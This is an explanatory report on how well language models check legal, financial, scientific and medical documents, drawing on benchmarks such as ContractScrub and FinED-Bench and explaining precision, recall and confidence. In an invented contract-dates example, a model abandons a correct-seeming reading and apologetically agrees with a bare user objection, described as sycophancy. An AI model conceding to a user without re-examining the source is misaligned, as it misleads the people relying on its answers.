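# How reliable language models are at expert document analysis, and why their confident errors survive a user's challenge

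## What is being asked of a language model that checks an expert document?

Document checking means reading a finished document to find what is wrong, missing or inconsistent. Lawyers do it in the last days before two companies sign a contract, auditors do it to accounts, and engineers do it to specifications. The work is slow and requires expertise, so it is expensive. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, software companies have sold tools that use language models to do some of it. By February 2025, the directory Legaltech Hub listed more than 80 AI assistants for lawyers, according to Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compared four such tools with practising lawyers.

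A language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. The average token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to an explainer from the University of New Mexico. At each step the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main stages. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text, from which it picks up patterns of language and a good deal of general knowledge. They then refine it with further examples and with rewards, some for outputs people prefer and some for answers a computer can verify. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

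A model answering a question about a contract draws on what it learned in training and on the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, likens the window to working memory. The largest Claude windows take a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, enough for nearly any contract and its exhibits. But a model won't necessarily use a clause well just because it is in the window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the text grows. Many products also save space by running a search first and passing the model only a few passages, so a user may upload a whole agreement and get an answer based on two pages of it.

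### Four kinds of document work

People say that a model can "review" a contract and mean quite different jobs by it.

The simplest task is extraction, in which the model has to find a specified kind of text in a document. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the standard test of it, *CUAD* (2021), from 510 commercial contracts in which law students had marked 41 kinds of clause and experienced lawyers had checked their work. The model gets the name of a clause type, such as governing law or renewal term, and has to highlight the matching text. That text can be hard to find, because any one type takes up only about 0.25% of a contract on average.

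In question answering, the user names the issue and the model reads the document and explains. Vals AI, for example, asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers in the comparison group correctly answered that it could, but lost marks for not mentioning that a cure period (time to fix the breach) sometimes applied. The graders could deduct those marks because the law firms that supplied the 30 questions had also listed the points a good answer must contain, 77 in total.

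A model gets much less help when it is asked to check a document. Transactional lawyers call this work scrubbing, and *ContractScrub*, the first benchmark for it, describes it as a final review for faults such as misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. The model may know these categories, but it doesn't know how many faults the contract has or where they are.

The last kind of work is the finished deliverable, meaning a memo, report or marked-up agreement that a senior colleague could send on. Harvey, a legal software company, built its Legal Agent Benchmark from tasks of this kind. Each has an instruction, a file of client materials and a work product to submit for review. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the task is to write a report on the change-of-control and assignment provisions in a takeover target's contracts.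 Graders mark the result against a list of yes-or-no criteria, which Harvey's totals put at around sixty per task on average. The criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria that the work satisfies, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it satisfies every one. A report that meets 57 of 60 criteria has a criterion pass rate of 95% but counts as a failure in the all-pass rate. A deliverable can also contain a material hallucination, which is an invented or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, such as a consent requirement that appears in none of the contracts.

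Hendrycks and colleagues rank counseling above all of this. Counseling means telling a client what a clause means for its business and what to do about it. That advice depends on the client's industry, priorities and tolerance for risk, and much of that information isn't in the document. A high score for finding clauses is weak evidence of how well a model can counsel a client or check a document.

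### Scoring a checker

Suppose a contract contains 10 defects. A model reads it and raises 8 flags, of which 6 point to real defects and 2 are false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are real, here 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of real defects that the model found, here 6/10 or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

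Recall alone is easy to game. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models notice deleted text, uses F1 because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the entire document. If the contract above has 200 clauses and each defect is in a different clause, flagging every clause gives 100% recall, 5% precision and an F1 below 0.10.

Even so, recall matters most to whoever signs the contract. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses ContractScrub as one of its tests, ranks models by recall because a lawyer can easily dismiss a false flag but can't do anything about a defect that nobody flagged. That seems right as long as there are few false flags. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that at a precision of about 30%, a lawyer reads two irrelevant clauses for every relevant one. Over a hundred-page agreement, a tired reader will start dismissing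 real defects along with the false flags.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An expert can measure precision by judging each of the 8 flags, but to measure recall, someone must already have found all 10 defects. The same problem arises in searches of large bodies of text. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) sorted millions of chatbot conversations by the kind of work involved. It estimated precision by checking a sample of 50 matches, but estimating recall took further experiments to predict what a much wider search would have found. By that estimate, the original search had covered only 18% of what the wider one would have found.

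Pooling the findings of several checkers doesn't establish how many issues a document contains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a test in which 11 models referee 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. Together the models found 645 of them. The best single model found 77% of the known issues, but someone without the answer key might have taken 645 as the total and concluded that it found 86%.

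Benchmark builders therefore make the answer key themselves, usually by planting errors. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) took real contracts and produced more than 7,500 altered versions with ten categories of discrepancy. For ContractScrub, as *Thomson* describes, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice went through 44 contracts, recorded the defects already there and inserted more. Planting gives a known number of errors, but they may differ from the ones drafters actually make. If the people making the key miss a real defect, a model that finds it gets marked down for a false alarm.

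Expert documents are less accurate than they look. To test whether models can spot omissions in doctors' notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues first audited 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the same consultations (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts instead of the notes.

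### What isn't there

Omissions, such as a missing cap on liability, are especially hard to catch. A checker that reads clause 9 has at least a chance of noticing a wrong date there, but an omission leaves no text to point at. According to Fox and colleagues, this is why the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

When researchers plant both kinds of error, models find wrongly added text more reliably than missing text. Fu and colleagues gave models an original text and an edited copy and asked what had changed. Three models from early 2025 scored at least 86% F1 on inserted lines, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to name deleted lines. These models could compare the copy with the original, which a contract checker can rarely do. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), planted mistakes in answer keys and found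 that models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their models mostly answered without written reasoning, so the ratio may be smaller for models that reason first.

Omissions may not be harder for everyone to catch. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier planted-error study in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions at about the same rate as other errors. One plausible reason is that experienced readers have a mental list of what a document should contain. A doctor expects to see allergies in a note, and a lawyer expects a liability clause in a services agreement. Fox and colleagues recovered part of this ability in models by giving them a list of facts to verify one by one.

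### How sure the model is

A checker that misses things would be tolerable if it indicated where it was unsure. The two ways to measure whether it does this give different results.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 90% confidence to a hundred answers and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if a model gives two wrong answers, at 60% and 95% confidence, and three right ones, at 80%, 90% and 97%, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the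 lower confidence in four of those pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence scores can't help a lawyer decide which answers to double-check. For contract review, a model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct is therefore usually more useful than its calibration.

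### The Termination Date conversation

In an invented example, a consultancy works for a retailer under a services agreement. Clause 1 defines "Termination Date" as the last day of the notice period. Clause 12 lets either side end the agreement on 30 days' notice, and clause 18 requires the consultancy to return the retailer's papers on the Termination Date. The retailer gives notice on 1 March. The notice period ends on 31 March, so the papers are due that day.

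A manager at the consultancy uploads the agreement and asks when the papers must be returned. The model answers, without qualification, that they are due on 1 March, the day notice is given. The manager writes, "I don't think that's right." The model apologises, agrees, and changes the date to 15 March, without having consulted clause 1 for either answer.

There are three separate failures here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

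One is the wrong reading. Clause 1 contains a local definition, a special meaning that one document gives to a term, and the model used the ordinary meaning instead. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra how long a party to a real contract had to keep up its insurance. The contract defined "Term" as running from the Signing Date to the End Date, and the model answered correctly only when it was given that definition. The definition may not reach the model. When Wu and Xiao ran a search step over CUAD contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages it returned contained the relevant definition. Asking again may not help, because the model may give 1 March every time, which they call a stable error.

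Another problem is the model's confidence. The 1 March answer looked just like a correct one, so the manager had no cue to open clause 1. If the model had added that it was relying on clause 18 and had not consulted a definition, the wrong date would have done much less damage. Wu and Xiao compare a check that relies on hesitation to a teacher who reviews only the answers where a student hesitated, and so misses confident mistakes.

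The model also conceded without re-examination, which would have meant testing the disputed claim against the source text or the reasoning. The manager's message is a challenge, meaning a message that disputes the answer, and a bare one, because it gives no reason and no alternative date. The reply is a concession because it apologises and says the manager is right. The manager's five words contain no information about notice periods, so 15 March has no more support than 1 March had. This looks like a case of sycophancy, the term researchers use for a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, although one exchange can't establish the cause.

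This last failure would have occurred even if the second date had been right. If the model had guessed 31 March, the exchange would have counted towards its correction rate, the share of wrong answers that become right after a challenge, and the manager would have accepted a guess. If it had first answered 31 March and then changed to 15 March, the same behaviour would have counted towards its cave rate, the share of right answers that become wrong. A model that re-examined the claim would find clause 1, read it together with clause 12, count the days and answer 31 March, and it would repeat that answer if the manager objected.

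## How many errors do models find in legal, financial and technical documents?

In most published tests, the better models find between half and three quarters of the errors in a document. They do best on mistakes visible within one sentence, such as an impossible date, and much worse when they have to redo a calculation, compare distant passages or know what a clause is for. Many also raise so many false alarms that their flags are hardly worth reading. The tests have quite different rules, so a score of 65% in one and 50% in another doesn't mean that contracts are easier to check than financial reports.

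### The last read before signing

ContractScrub, the benchmark that lawyers built for final contract review, contains 3,014 items in 44 contracts, but only half are errors. *Thomson* reports 1,505 items in one of the nine categories, where the model just lists the terms that the contract defines. The other eight categories contain 1,509 errors, or about 34 per contract. The most common errors are capitalised terms that the contract never defines (689) and defined terms that appear without their capitals (317). Another 130 are references to the wrong party, and the remaining five categories contain 373.

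The model gets the whole contract and one category of error at a time, and has to return every error in that category with its location. For a wrong cross-reference, for example, it has to report that clause 7(a)(i) points to clause 9.1 instead of 10.1. The main score is macro-average recall, which averages the recall in each category with equal weight, so it can differ from the share of all errors found. Finding all 689 undefined terms raises the score no more than finding every error in a category of 75. Equal weighting seems sensible, since naming the wrong party in an indemnity does more harm than a stray capital letter.

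Thomson is a model for legal and other professional work. Its developers tested it and its competitors on ContractScrub and on the multiple-choice section of the American bar exam.

| Model | ContractScrub, macro-average recall (%) | Bar exam, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 95.9 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 90.8 |
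| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 86.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 77.3 |

Two models in the table pass 60%. *ContractScrub* reports only one model above 60% in its abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and one reaching 75% in the abstract of a later version, from August 2026. The results most likely differ because the later version includes newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since those in the table. Even a model that found 75% of the errors in every category would miss eight or nine in a contract with 34.

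Ignorance of the law can't be the main problem, given the bar exam scores. ContractScrub hardly tests law, because a term is right or wrong according to the contract's own conventions. The training history of Thomson-1.0-Large also suggests that legal knowledge isn't the main problem. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 40.9%. An intermediate version, retrained to change the model's values, already scored 55.4%, nearly as much as the finished legal model. Perhaps the score depends more on how persistently a model works through a long list than on what it knows, though one model's history is weak evidence.

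Running the model several times helps a little. When the Thomson team had the model generate three answers and merge them in a fourth call, recall rose from 56.3% to 58.7%. Either the three answers missed much the same faults or the merging step dropped some of the correct findings. In the team's wider experiments, merging achieved only about 40% of the improvement that picking the best answer each time would have given.

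### Finding a clause, finding a contradiction

Models should have an easier time when a question names the issue, and on some questions they do.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from mid-2025 on 4,128 extraction questions about 102 CUAD contracts, such as when the contract took effect or whether it granted a licence. For 70% of the questions, the right answer was "no related clause". An answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole passage that the annotators had marked. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F1, at 0.644, just ahead of the full GPT-4.1 at 0.641, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.497. The paper also reports F2, which gives more weight to recall. Together, F1 and F2 imply that GPT-4.1 and Gemini both had a recall of about 70%, but that precision was about 60% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for Gemini.

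The most harmful mistake in this test is answering "no related clause" when the contract contains one, because a lawyer who trusts that answer stops looking. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake for 1.1% of the clauses that were present, and GPT-4.1 for 7.1%. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model that a law firm could run on its own computers, made it for 30.6%. Firms that keep client documents off outside servers are the most likely to use such models, so they may also be wrongly told most often that a clause is missing.

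Contradictions are harder for models to find than clauses. ContractNLI, another contract dataset, pairs each contract with a set of short statements, and the model decides whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), nine open models found between 13% and 56% of the contradictions. Ministral-3 14B, which found the most, had a precision of 19%, so about four in five of the contradictions it reported were not contradictions.

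Larger models do better. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports tests of models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 on 30 contracts, with 17 statements for each contract. One of these OpenAI models correctly classified 93% of the statements that the contracts supported and 71% (34 of 48) of those they contradicted, but only 56% of the 182 that they didn't mention. For the other 80 of those 182, it gave an answer that the text couldn't justify. If a user asks such a model whether a contract deals with data breaches, a yes may therefore be unreliable.

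### Contracts with planted discrepancies

Models got some of the lowest scores in contract checking on the altered contracts in *Better Call CLAUSE*, though the test itself may be part of the reason.

Language models largely built the dataset. They picked a place in a real contract, changed the text and wrote an explanation of the change. Some changes contradict another passage of the same contract, and others contradict outside law. Each group has five kinds: ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. A Gemini model then removed changes it judged too weak. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic. Three specialists in language processing, not lawyers, reviewed a quarter of the dataset and accepted 98.6% of what they reviewed.

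In the easiest task, four models from 2024 and 2025 received the original and the altered contract and had to say yes or no when asked if there was a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for about 92% of the CUAD contracts with a planted legal ambiguity, but its precision was 49%, meaning that only about half of its yes answers were correct. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the untouched contracts, so its answers contained almost no information about which contracts had been changed.

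GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the CUAD contracts was 32% to 36%, which is strangely far below chance for a yes-or-no question. One possible explanation is that the untouched contracts, which come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had errors of their own. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* suggests that such errors are common, though Spellbook sells AI software for contracts and has an interest in a high number. Even if the real share is half that, some of the false alarms may have been real errors.

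GPT-4o-mini's figures imply that it answered yes for about 82% of the untouched contracts and only 48% of the altered ones. Pre-existing errors wouldn't explain why the rate was higher for the untouched contracts. The yes-or-no results are therefore weak evidence about how well models check contracts, but they do show that a buyer should give little weight to a recall of 92%.

Omitting a clause from a contract can be expensive. Choudhury et al.'s benchmark paper cites *Perini v. Greate Bay*, a dispute over a casino renovation whose contract had no waiver of consequential damages. The builder was held liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

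### What a clause does to the client

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a contract is a bad deal even though it has no drafting errors. The test used twelve model contracts from the Japan Patent Office and Japan's economy ministry. The language model played a start-up's lawyer. Given a short scenario and one clause from the other side, it had to list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and redraft the clause.

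The answer key came from the official commentary on the contracts, which a committee wrote under lawyers' supervision. Claude Opus 5.5 condensed the commentary into three to six points per clause, and Shin spot-checked the result. On the 93 test clauses, Opus 5.5 itself covered 47.5% of the points. The open models, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor, covered between 17% and 27%.

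The 47.5% figure calls for caution. Opus both wrote the checklists and graded the answers, so its grading may have been biased towards its own work. On the other hand, full marks would require reproducing everything of note in a government commentary. Shin's comparison also includes no human lawyer, and a good one given a single clause and a short briefing might well leave out half the points too.

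Still, the result rules out document length and a lack of legal knowledge as explanations for why models miss things. Each question contained a single clause, and Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of the 2026 Japanese bar exam. It also scored 97.8% when drafting a whole contract from a list of agreed terms.

One clause in the test, from a trademark licence, requires the licensee to ask for consent before using the mark on similar goods. According to the commentary, the clause is there because Article 53 of Japan's Trademark Act lets anyone demand cancellation of the registration if a licensee misuses the mark. Opus raised that risk. Shin's own model wrote a fluent review about missing royalties, an unclear term and weak quality control, but never mentioned cancellation. A client reading that review would have no reason to suspect that it missed the main point.

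Shin then tried to improve the open model by planting 26 kinds of one-sided problem, such as uncapped liability for one party, in sound clauses and training the model on reviews that caught them. Its coverage of the official points stayed at 24%. Learning to spot planted problems apparently didn't help the model find what the lawyers behind the commentary thought important. This is a concern for most of these benchmarks, which also rely on planted errors.

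### Financial reports

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, the largest test of this kind for finance. It has 973 Chinese documents, from stock research to insurance contracts, with 4,123 planted errors. All the documents date from after February 2025, so the tested models hadn't seen them in training. Financial experts wrote sample errors, GPT-4o produced similar ones to fit each document, and five experts removed any that weren't really errors or that introduced other errors.

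The errors fall into three groups. General errors, such as a date of 31 April, can be spotted without expertise. Financial domain errors take some expertise to spot, such as a statement that a company raised "equity" through debt financing. Reasoning errors only become apparent when the reader connects two statements, such as a bid deadline of 23 May and a bid opening on 22 May.

GPT-4o had the highest overall F1, at 48%. It scored 52% on general errors, 47% on domain errors and 38% on reasoning errors. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the runner-up, dropped more steeply, from 51% on general errors to 29% on reasoning errors. The scoring was strict, since a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the right kind of error. For example, GPT-4o flagged a report that gave a waste incineration capacity in square metres per day, but got no credit because it called this a format error instead of a unit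 error.

GPT-4o's 48% is a weak measure of the state of the art because the model dates from 2024 and was tested on errors it had written and screened itself, which may have helped it. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) raises the same concern about its own synthetic passages, since models from the same families wrote the passages and were tested on them. He and colleagues also report a newer score, from a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. GPT-5 found 50% of those errors with a precision of 57%, for an F1 of 53%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

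How people use a model matters almost as much as which model they choose. Qwen3-14B's overall F1 fell from 43% to 27% when its written reasoning was switched off. He and colleagues also compared a single request for all kinds of error with separate requests for each kind. Across the open models in that comparison, separate requests raised average recall from 28% to 37% but lowered precision from 37% to 16%. That trade might suit someone with time to read many false alarms, but probably not most people checking a prospectus the night before publication.

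False alarms are an even bigger problem in company accounts. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could judge if the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies were consistent. Some sets of accounts were left clean, and others had one number changed by between 0.5% and 20%. The main comparison used 62 altered sets and 43 clean ones. In nine of the fourteen model runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts as inconsistent.

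Panda traces this to incomplete information and to the prompt, which gave the models a list of accounting relationships to check. The accounts in the test had about 37 lines each, far fewer than a full filing. A model might check, for example, whether retained earnings grew by the amount of net income. They won't have if the company paid a dividend, and if the dividend line is missing, correct accounts will appear to contain an error. A careful accountant would say there wasn't enough information to tell.

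At least one model, though, could do the arithmetic without flagging correct accounts. In one run it found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. When Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in real reports, the model's recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms.

### Long documents

FinED-Bench scores fall sharply as documents get longer. The best F1 by any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short. It was 45% on public tender announcements, 29% on legal documents, 15% on stock market prospectuses and under 10% on bond prospectuses.

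Part of that fall would happen even if the model read every page equally well, because errors are sparser in the longest documents. The 24 longest average about 71,500 words and contain three or four errors each, or one per 20,000 words, compared with about one per thousand words in the main set. A checker that always finds half of the errors and raises one false alarm per thousand words would find two errors and raise four false alarms in a 4,000-word document with four errors, for an F1 of 0.40. In an 80,000-word document with four errors, its recall would be the same, but it would raise 80 false alarms and its F1 would be below 0.05.

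The document types differ in the kinds of errors planted in them as well as in length. He and colleagues planted mostly clause conflicts, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording in contracts and legal texts, and more number and date errors in research reports. Models find some kinds of errors much more easily than others.

But document length itself does seem to make models somewhat less accurate. He et al. divided documents into three parts and found that most models did worst on errors in the middle. Qwen3-14B scored 23% on errors near the beginning, 13% in the middle and 21% near the end. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few models didn't follow this pattern and scores were low throughout.

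Splitting the document into pieces didn't help. The open models averaged an F1 of 31% with the whole document and 29% with the best piecemeal method. A model that sees one piece at a time can't detect that page 3 contradicts page 90, and FinED-Bench includes some planted errors that span distant passages.

### Scientific papers and medical notes

Scientific papers mix formulas, experiments and prose, so they give some idea of how models handle technical text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measured how many planted errors AI reviewers found in 24 papers. A model given a plain request caught 46% of altered symbols and numbers in formulas. OpenAIReview, a system that goes through the paper while keeping a running summary, did little better, at 47%.

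The summary did help with errors in the argument. OpenAIReview's recall was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than the plain request's for wrong claims, faulty reasoning and mistakes about experiments. That makes sense, because a reader has to remember the results to see that a conclusion overstates them. A changed symbol is usually visible where it occurs, though the model may still miss it.

Another system, coarse, found 20% of the wrong claims and 26% of the experimental errors. Some of these systems give only their five to ten most important comments on a paper, which limits how many planted errors they can find. A human referee who used ten comments to explain why the paper's whole approach fails would also do badly on this measure.

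Different models flag different problems. When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models reviewed the same papers with OpenAIReview, all three agreed on only about a third of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Similarly, in K2-Horizon's test on mathematical papers, the models together found clearly more than the best one alone. A review by another company's model therefore looks more promising than another run of the same model, although each additional model also adds its own false alarms.

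In medicine, the number of errors found depends heavily on who counts them. *One note in three* (2026) examines notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from patient consultations. In one case, the clinician said during a phone call that an examination wasn't possible, but the scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

To find such errors, the researchers used models as checkers in two stages. Twelve separate searches of every note produced 13,678 possible errors. The researchers filtered these for importance, then gave the remaining ones to two models from different families, along with the full note and transcript, and told them to refute each finding if they reasonably could. This design allows many false alarms in the first stage and relies on the second to remove them.

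The strictness of the second stage mattered a great deal. The researchers conclude that differences in review standards alone could produce gaps as wide as those between published human audits. The same is surely true of contracts. ContractScrub has about 34 errors per contract, some of them inserted on purpose, while Spellbook counts roughly one issue per contract in SEC filings. Much of that gap must come from whether minor errors, such as a missing capital letter, are counted.

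### Which errors get through

FinED-Bench has the most detailed breakdown by type of error. These are GPT-4o's results for nine of the fifteen types.

| Type of error | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | 91 | 43 |
| Wrong unit | 90 | 74 |
| Repeated statement | 83 | 46 |
| Dates that contradict each other | 80 | 39 |
| Statements that contradict each other | 68 | 32 |
| Clauses that conflict | 43 | 57 |
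| Wrong law or regulation cited | 27 | 60 |
| Calculation error | 22 | 6 |
| Ambiguous wording | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o was good at finding errors that break a simple rule that holds in every document, such as a date of 31 April or a capacity given in square metres per day. Even on these errors, its precision was modest. For example, it flagged the year in "first-quarter report for 2025" as an impossible date, presumably because its training data ended before 2025.

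Comparing two facts isn't always hard, since the model caught 80% of contradictory dates. Conflicts between clauses were harder to catch. Two clauses can be incompatible even when their wording is quite different, and a lawyer has to work out what each one requires to see the conflict. Spotting a wrong legal citation takes knowledge from outside the document, because the reader has to know what the cited regulation covers.

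Calculation errors are the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. Accountants have used software to check sums for decades, and a model that can run code can do the same. Ambiguous wording is harder to catch because there is no rule to apply, and the checker has to imagine how a hostile reader might use a phrase like "except in special circumstances". Training on thousands of planted errors raised Qwen3-14B's F1 on ambiguity from 2% to 26%, which is still low.

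Omissions are also among the errors that models detect least reliably. GPT-4o detected 74% of missing numbers, which leave a visible gap, as in "the area is square metres". It detected only 49% of omitted financial elements, such as the usual comparison with the previous week's price, where the sentence still reads well without the missing part.

### How people do on the same work

He and colleagues also had two second-year finance students check 100 of the FinED-Bench documents. The students' average scores can be compared with GPT-4o's scores on the benchmark.

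| Group of errors | GPT-4o recall (%) | GPT-4o precision (%) | Students' recall (%) | Students' precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 79 | 39 | 61 | 83 |
| Financial domain | 52 | 43 | 45 | 85 |
| Reasoning | 57 | 28 | 44 | 85 |

The students scored higher on F1, with 64% overall against GPT-4o's 48%, because GPT-4o raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o found more of the errors in all three groups, including the reasoning errors that are supposed to be the weak point of language models. For every ten reasoning errors, it would find about six and raise some fourteen false alarms, while the students would find four or five and raise about one.

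An experienced editor with an afternoon to check GPT-4o's twenty flags could end up with more corrections than the students' list offers. The students' list is better for someone who will act on a list without checking it.

Two students, neither of them a professional, are a weak baseline for human performance. They also checked only a sample of the documents, while GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the errors. A team of auditors would presumably find more than 44% of the reasoning errors. Experienced readers may be most useful for noticing what a document lacks, since the physicians in the study that Fox and colleagues cite didn't share the models' weakness on omissions.

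Professionals leave many errors in finished documents. In 50 real financial documents, He and colleagues counted 187 errors, or nearly four each, and more than half were general errors that take no expertise to spot. Spellbook found an average of 0.85 issues per contract at bigger companies and 1.31 elsewhere. One of the issues was a bond on which interest never starts. Company averages ranged from 0.18 to more than three, which Spellbook attributes to differences in templates and layers of review. These counts can't be used to calculate the human reviewers' recall, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers corrected before the documents came out.

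## Why are the wrong answers so confident?

When a language model misreads a contract, two things tend to hide the mistake. The text it received may contain nothing that conflicts with the wrong reading, so the answer shows no uncertainty. And when the model is uncertain, training has mostly rewarded answering anyway.

### A definition on another page

Wu and Xiao's work on local definitions, the source of the earlier insurance example, also describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a stranger starts trading under a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, the contract doesn't require the distributor to report it. GPT-5.6-terra got this right only when it was given the definition.

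When a product runs a search before the model answers, the search picks out the passages that most resemble the user's question. A question about reporting misuse resembles the reporting clause far more than a list of definitions at the front, which is presumably why the search step in Wu and Xiao's tests missed the needed definition more than half the time. The model then has to interpret "Trademarks" from the reporting clause alone. The word ordinarily covers any protected name or logo, and nothing in the clause favours a narrower meaning, so the model puts most of its probability on the broad reading and writes a plain yes. Anyone who checks that answer against the retrieved clause will find that they agree.

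A lawyer would take the capital T as a sign that the term is defined somewhere, and would look it up. Wu and Xiao explain the difference using the linguistic concept of common ground, the knowledge a writer expects the reader to share. Whoever drafted the reporting clause was writing for people who had the definitions available.

The strongest models almost always follow a special definition when the prompt supplies it. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time.

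Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to find out which words cause errors. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented, and some kept their usual meaning. Two models answered 456 multiple-choice questions about the terms without being given definitions. The last column shows how well DeepSeek's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

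| Class of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong (%) | GPT-6 Astra, wrong (%) | AUROC of DeepSeek's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.715 |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 | 0.644 |

The models did better on the invented words than on the redefined ones, even though the invented words are the rarest, so rarity can't explain the pattern. An invented word has no familiar meaning for a model to revert to.

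GPT-6 Astra is stronger than DeepSeek, but its advantage is smallest on redefined words. Its error rate is less than a third of DeepSeek's on words with their usual meaning, but only about a sixth lower on redefined words. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the pattern we would expect if the problem is missing information, because even a more capable model can't work out what is in Exhibit A without seeing it.

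### Asking the same question again

A common way to catch a made-up answer is to ask again and see whether it changes. This works when the model has no basis for any particular answer. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

Errors about redefined words often don't vary like that. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 761 of Wu and Xiao's questions once each and got 229 wrong. It then answered every question ten more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. For 93 of the 229 (41%), called stable errors, all ten new answers repeated the same mistake. A majority vote among the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229 (62%). The vote helped least with redefined words, where 65% of the errors remained.

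Oddly, all ten new answers were right for another 61 of the 229 questions. The first, wrong answer was supposed to be the model's most probable one, so the right answer should have had at most an even chance each time, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing ten times in a row. The two runs probably differed in something besides randomness, such as the prompt. This doesn't affect the finding of 93 repeated errors, but voting might have corrected fewer mistakes if the runs had matched.

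Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. On redefined words, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than chance given the sample size. Stated confidence was somewhat useful on invented words, perhaps because an unfamiliar word makes the model less sure.

Confidence scores become much more informative once the model has the text it needs. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports confidence in its own answers. On contract questions, the AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.64 without an explanation of the term and 0.87 with one drafted from the contract. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that low-confidence warnings are least reliable when the model lacks the text it needs, which is when a reader most needs the warning.

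The model can't supply the missing meaning from its own knowledge. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of each term before answering, it fixed 86 errors and introduced 79 new ones. With the document's definition instead, it fixed 209 and introduced 6.

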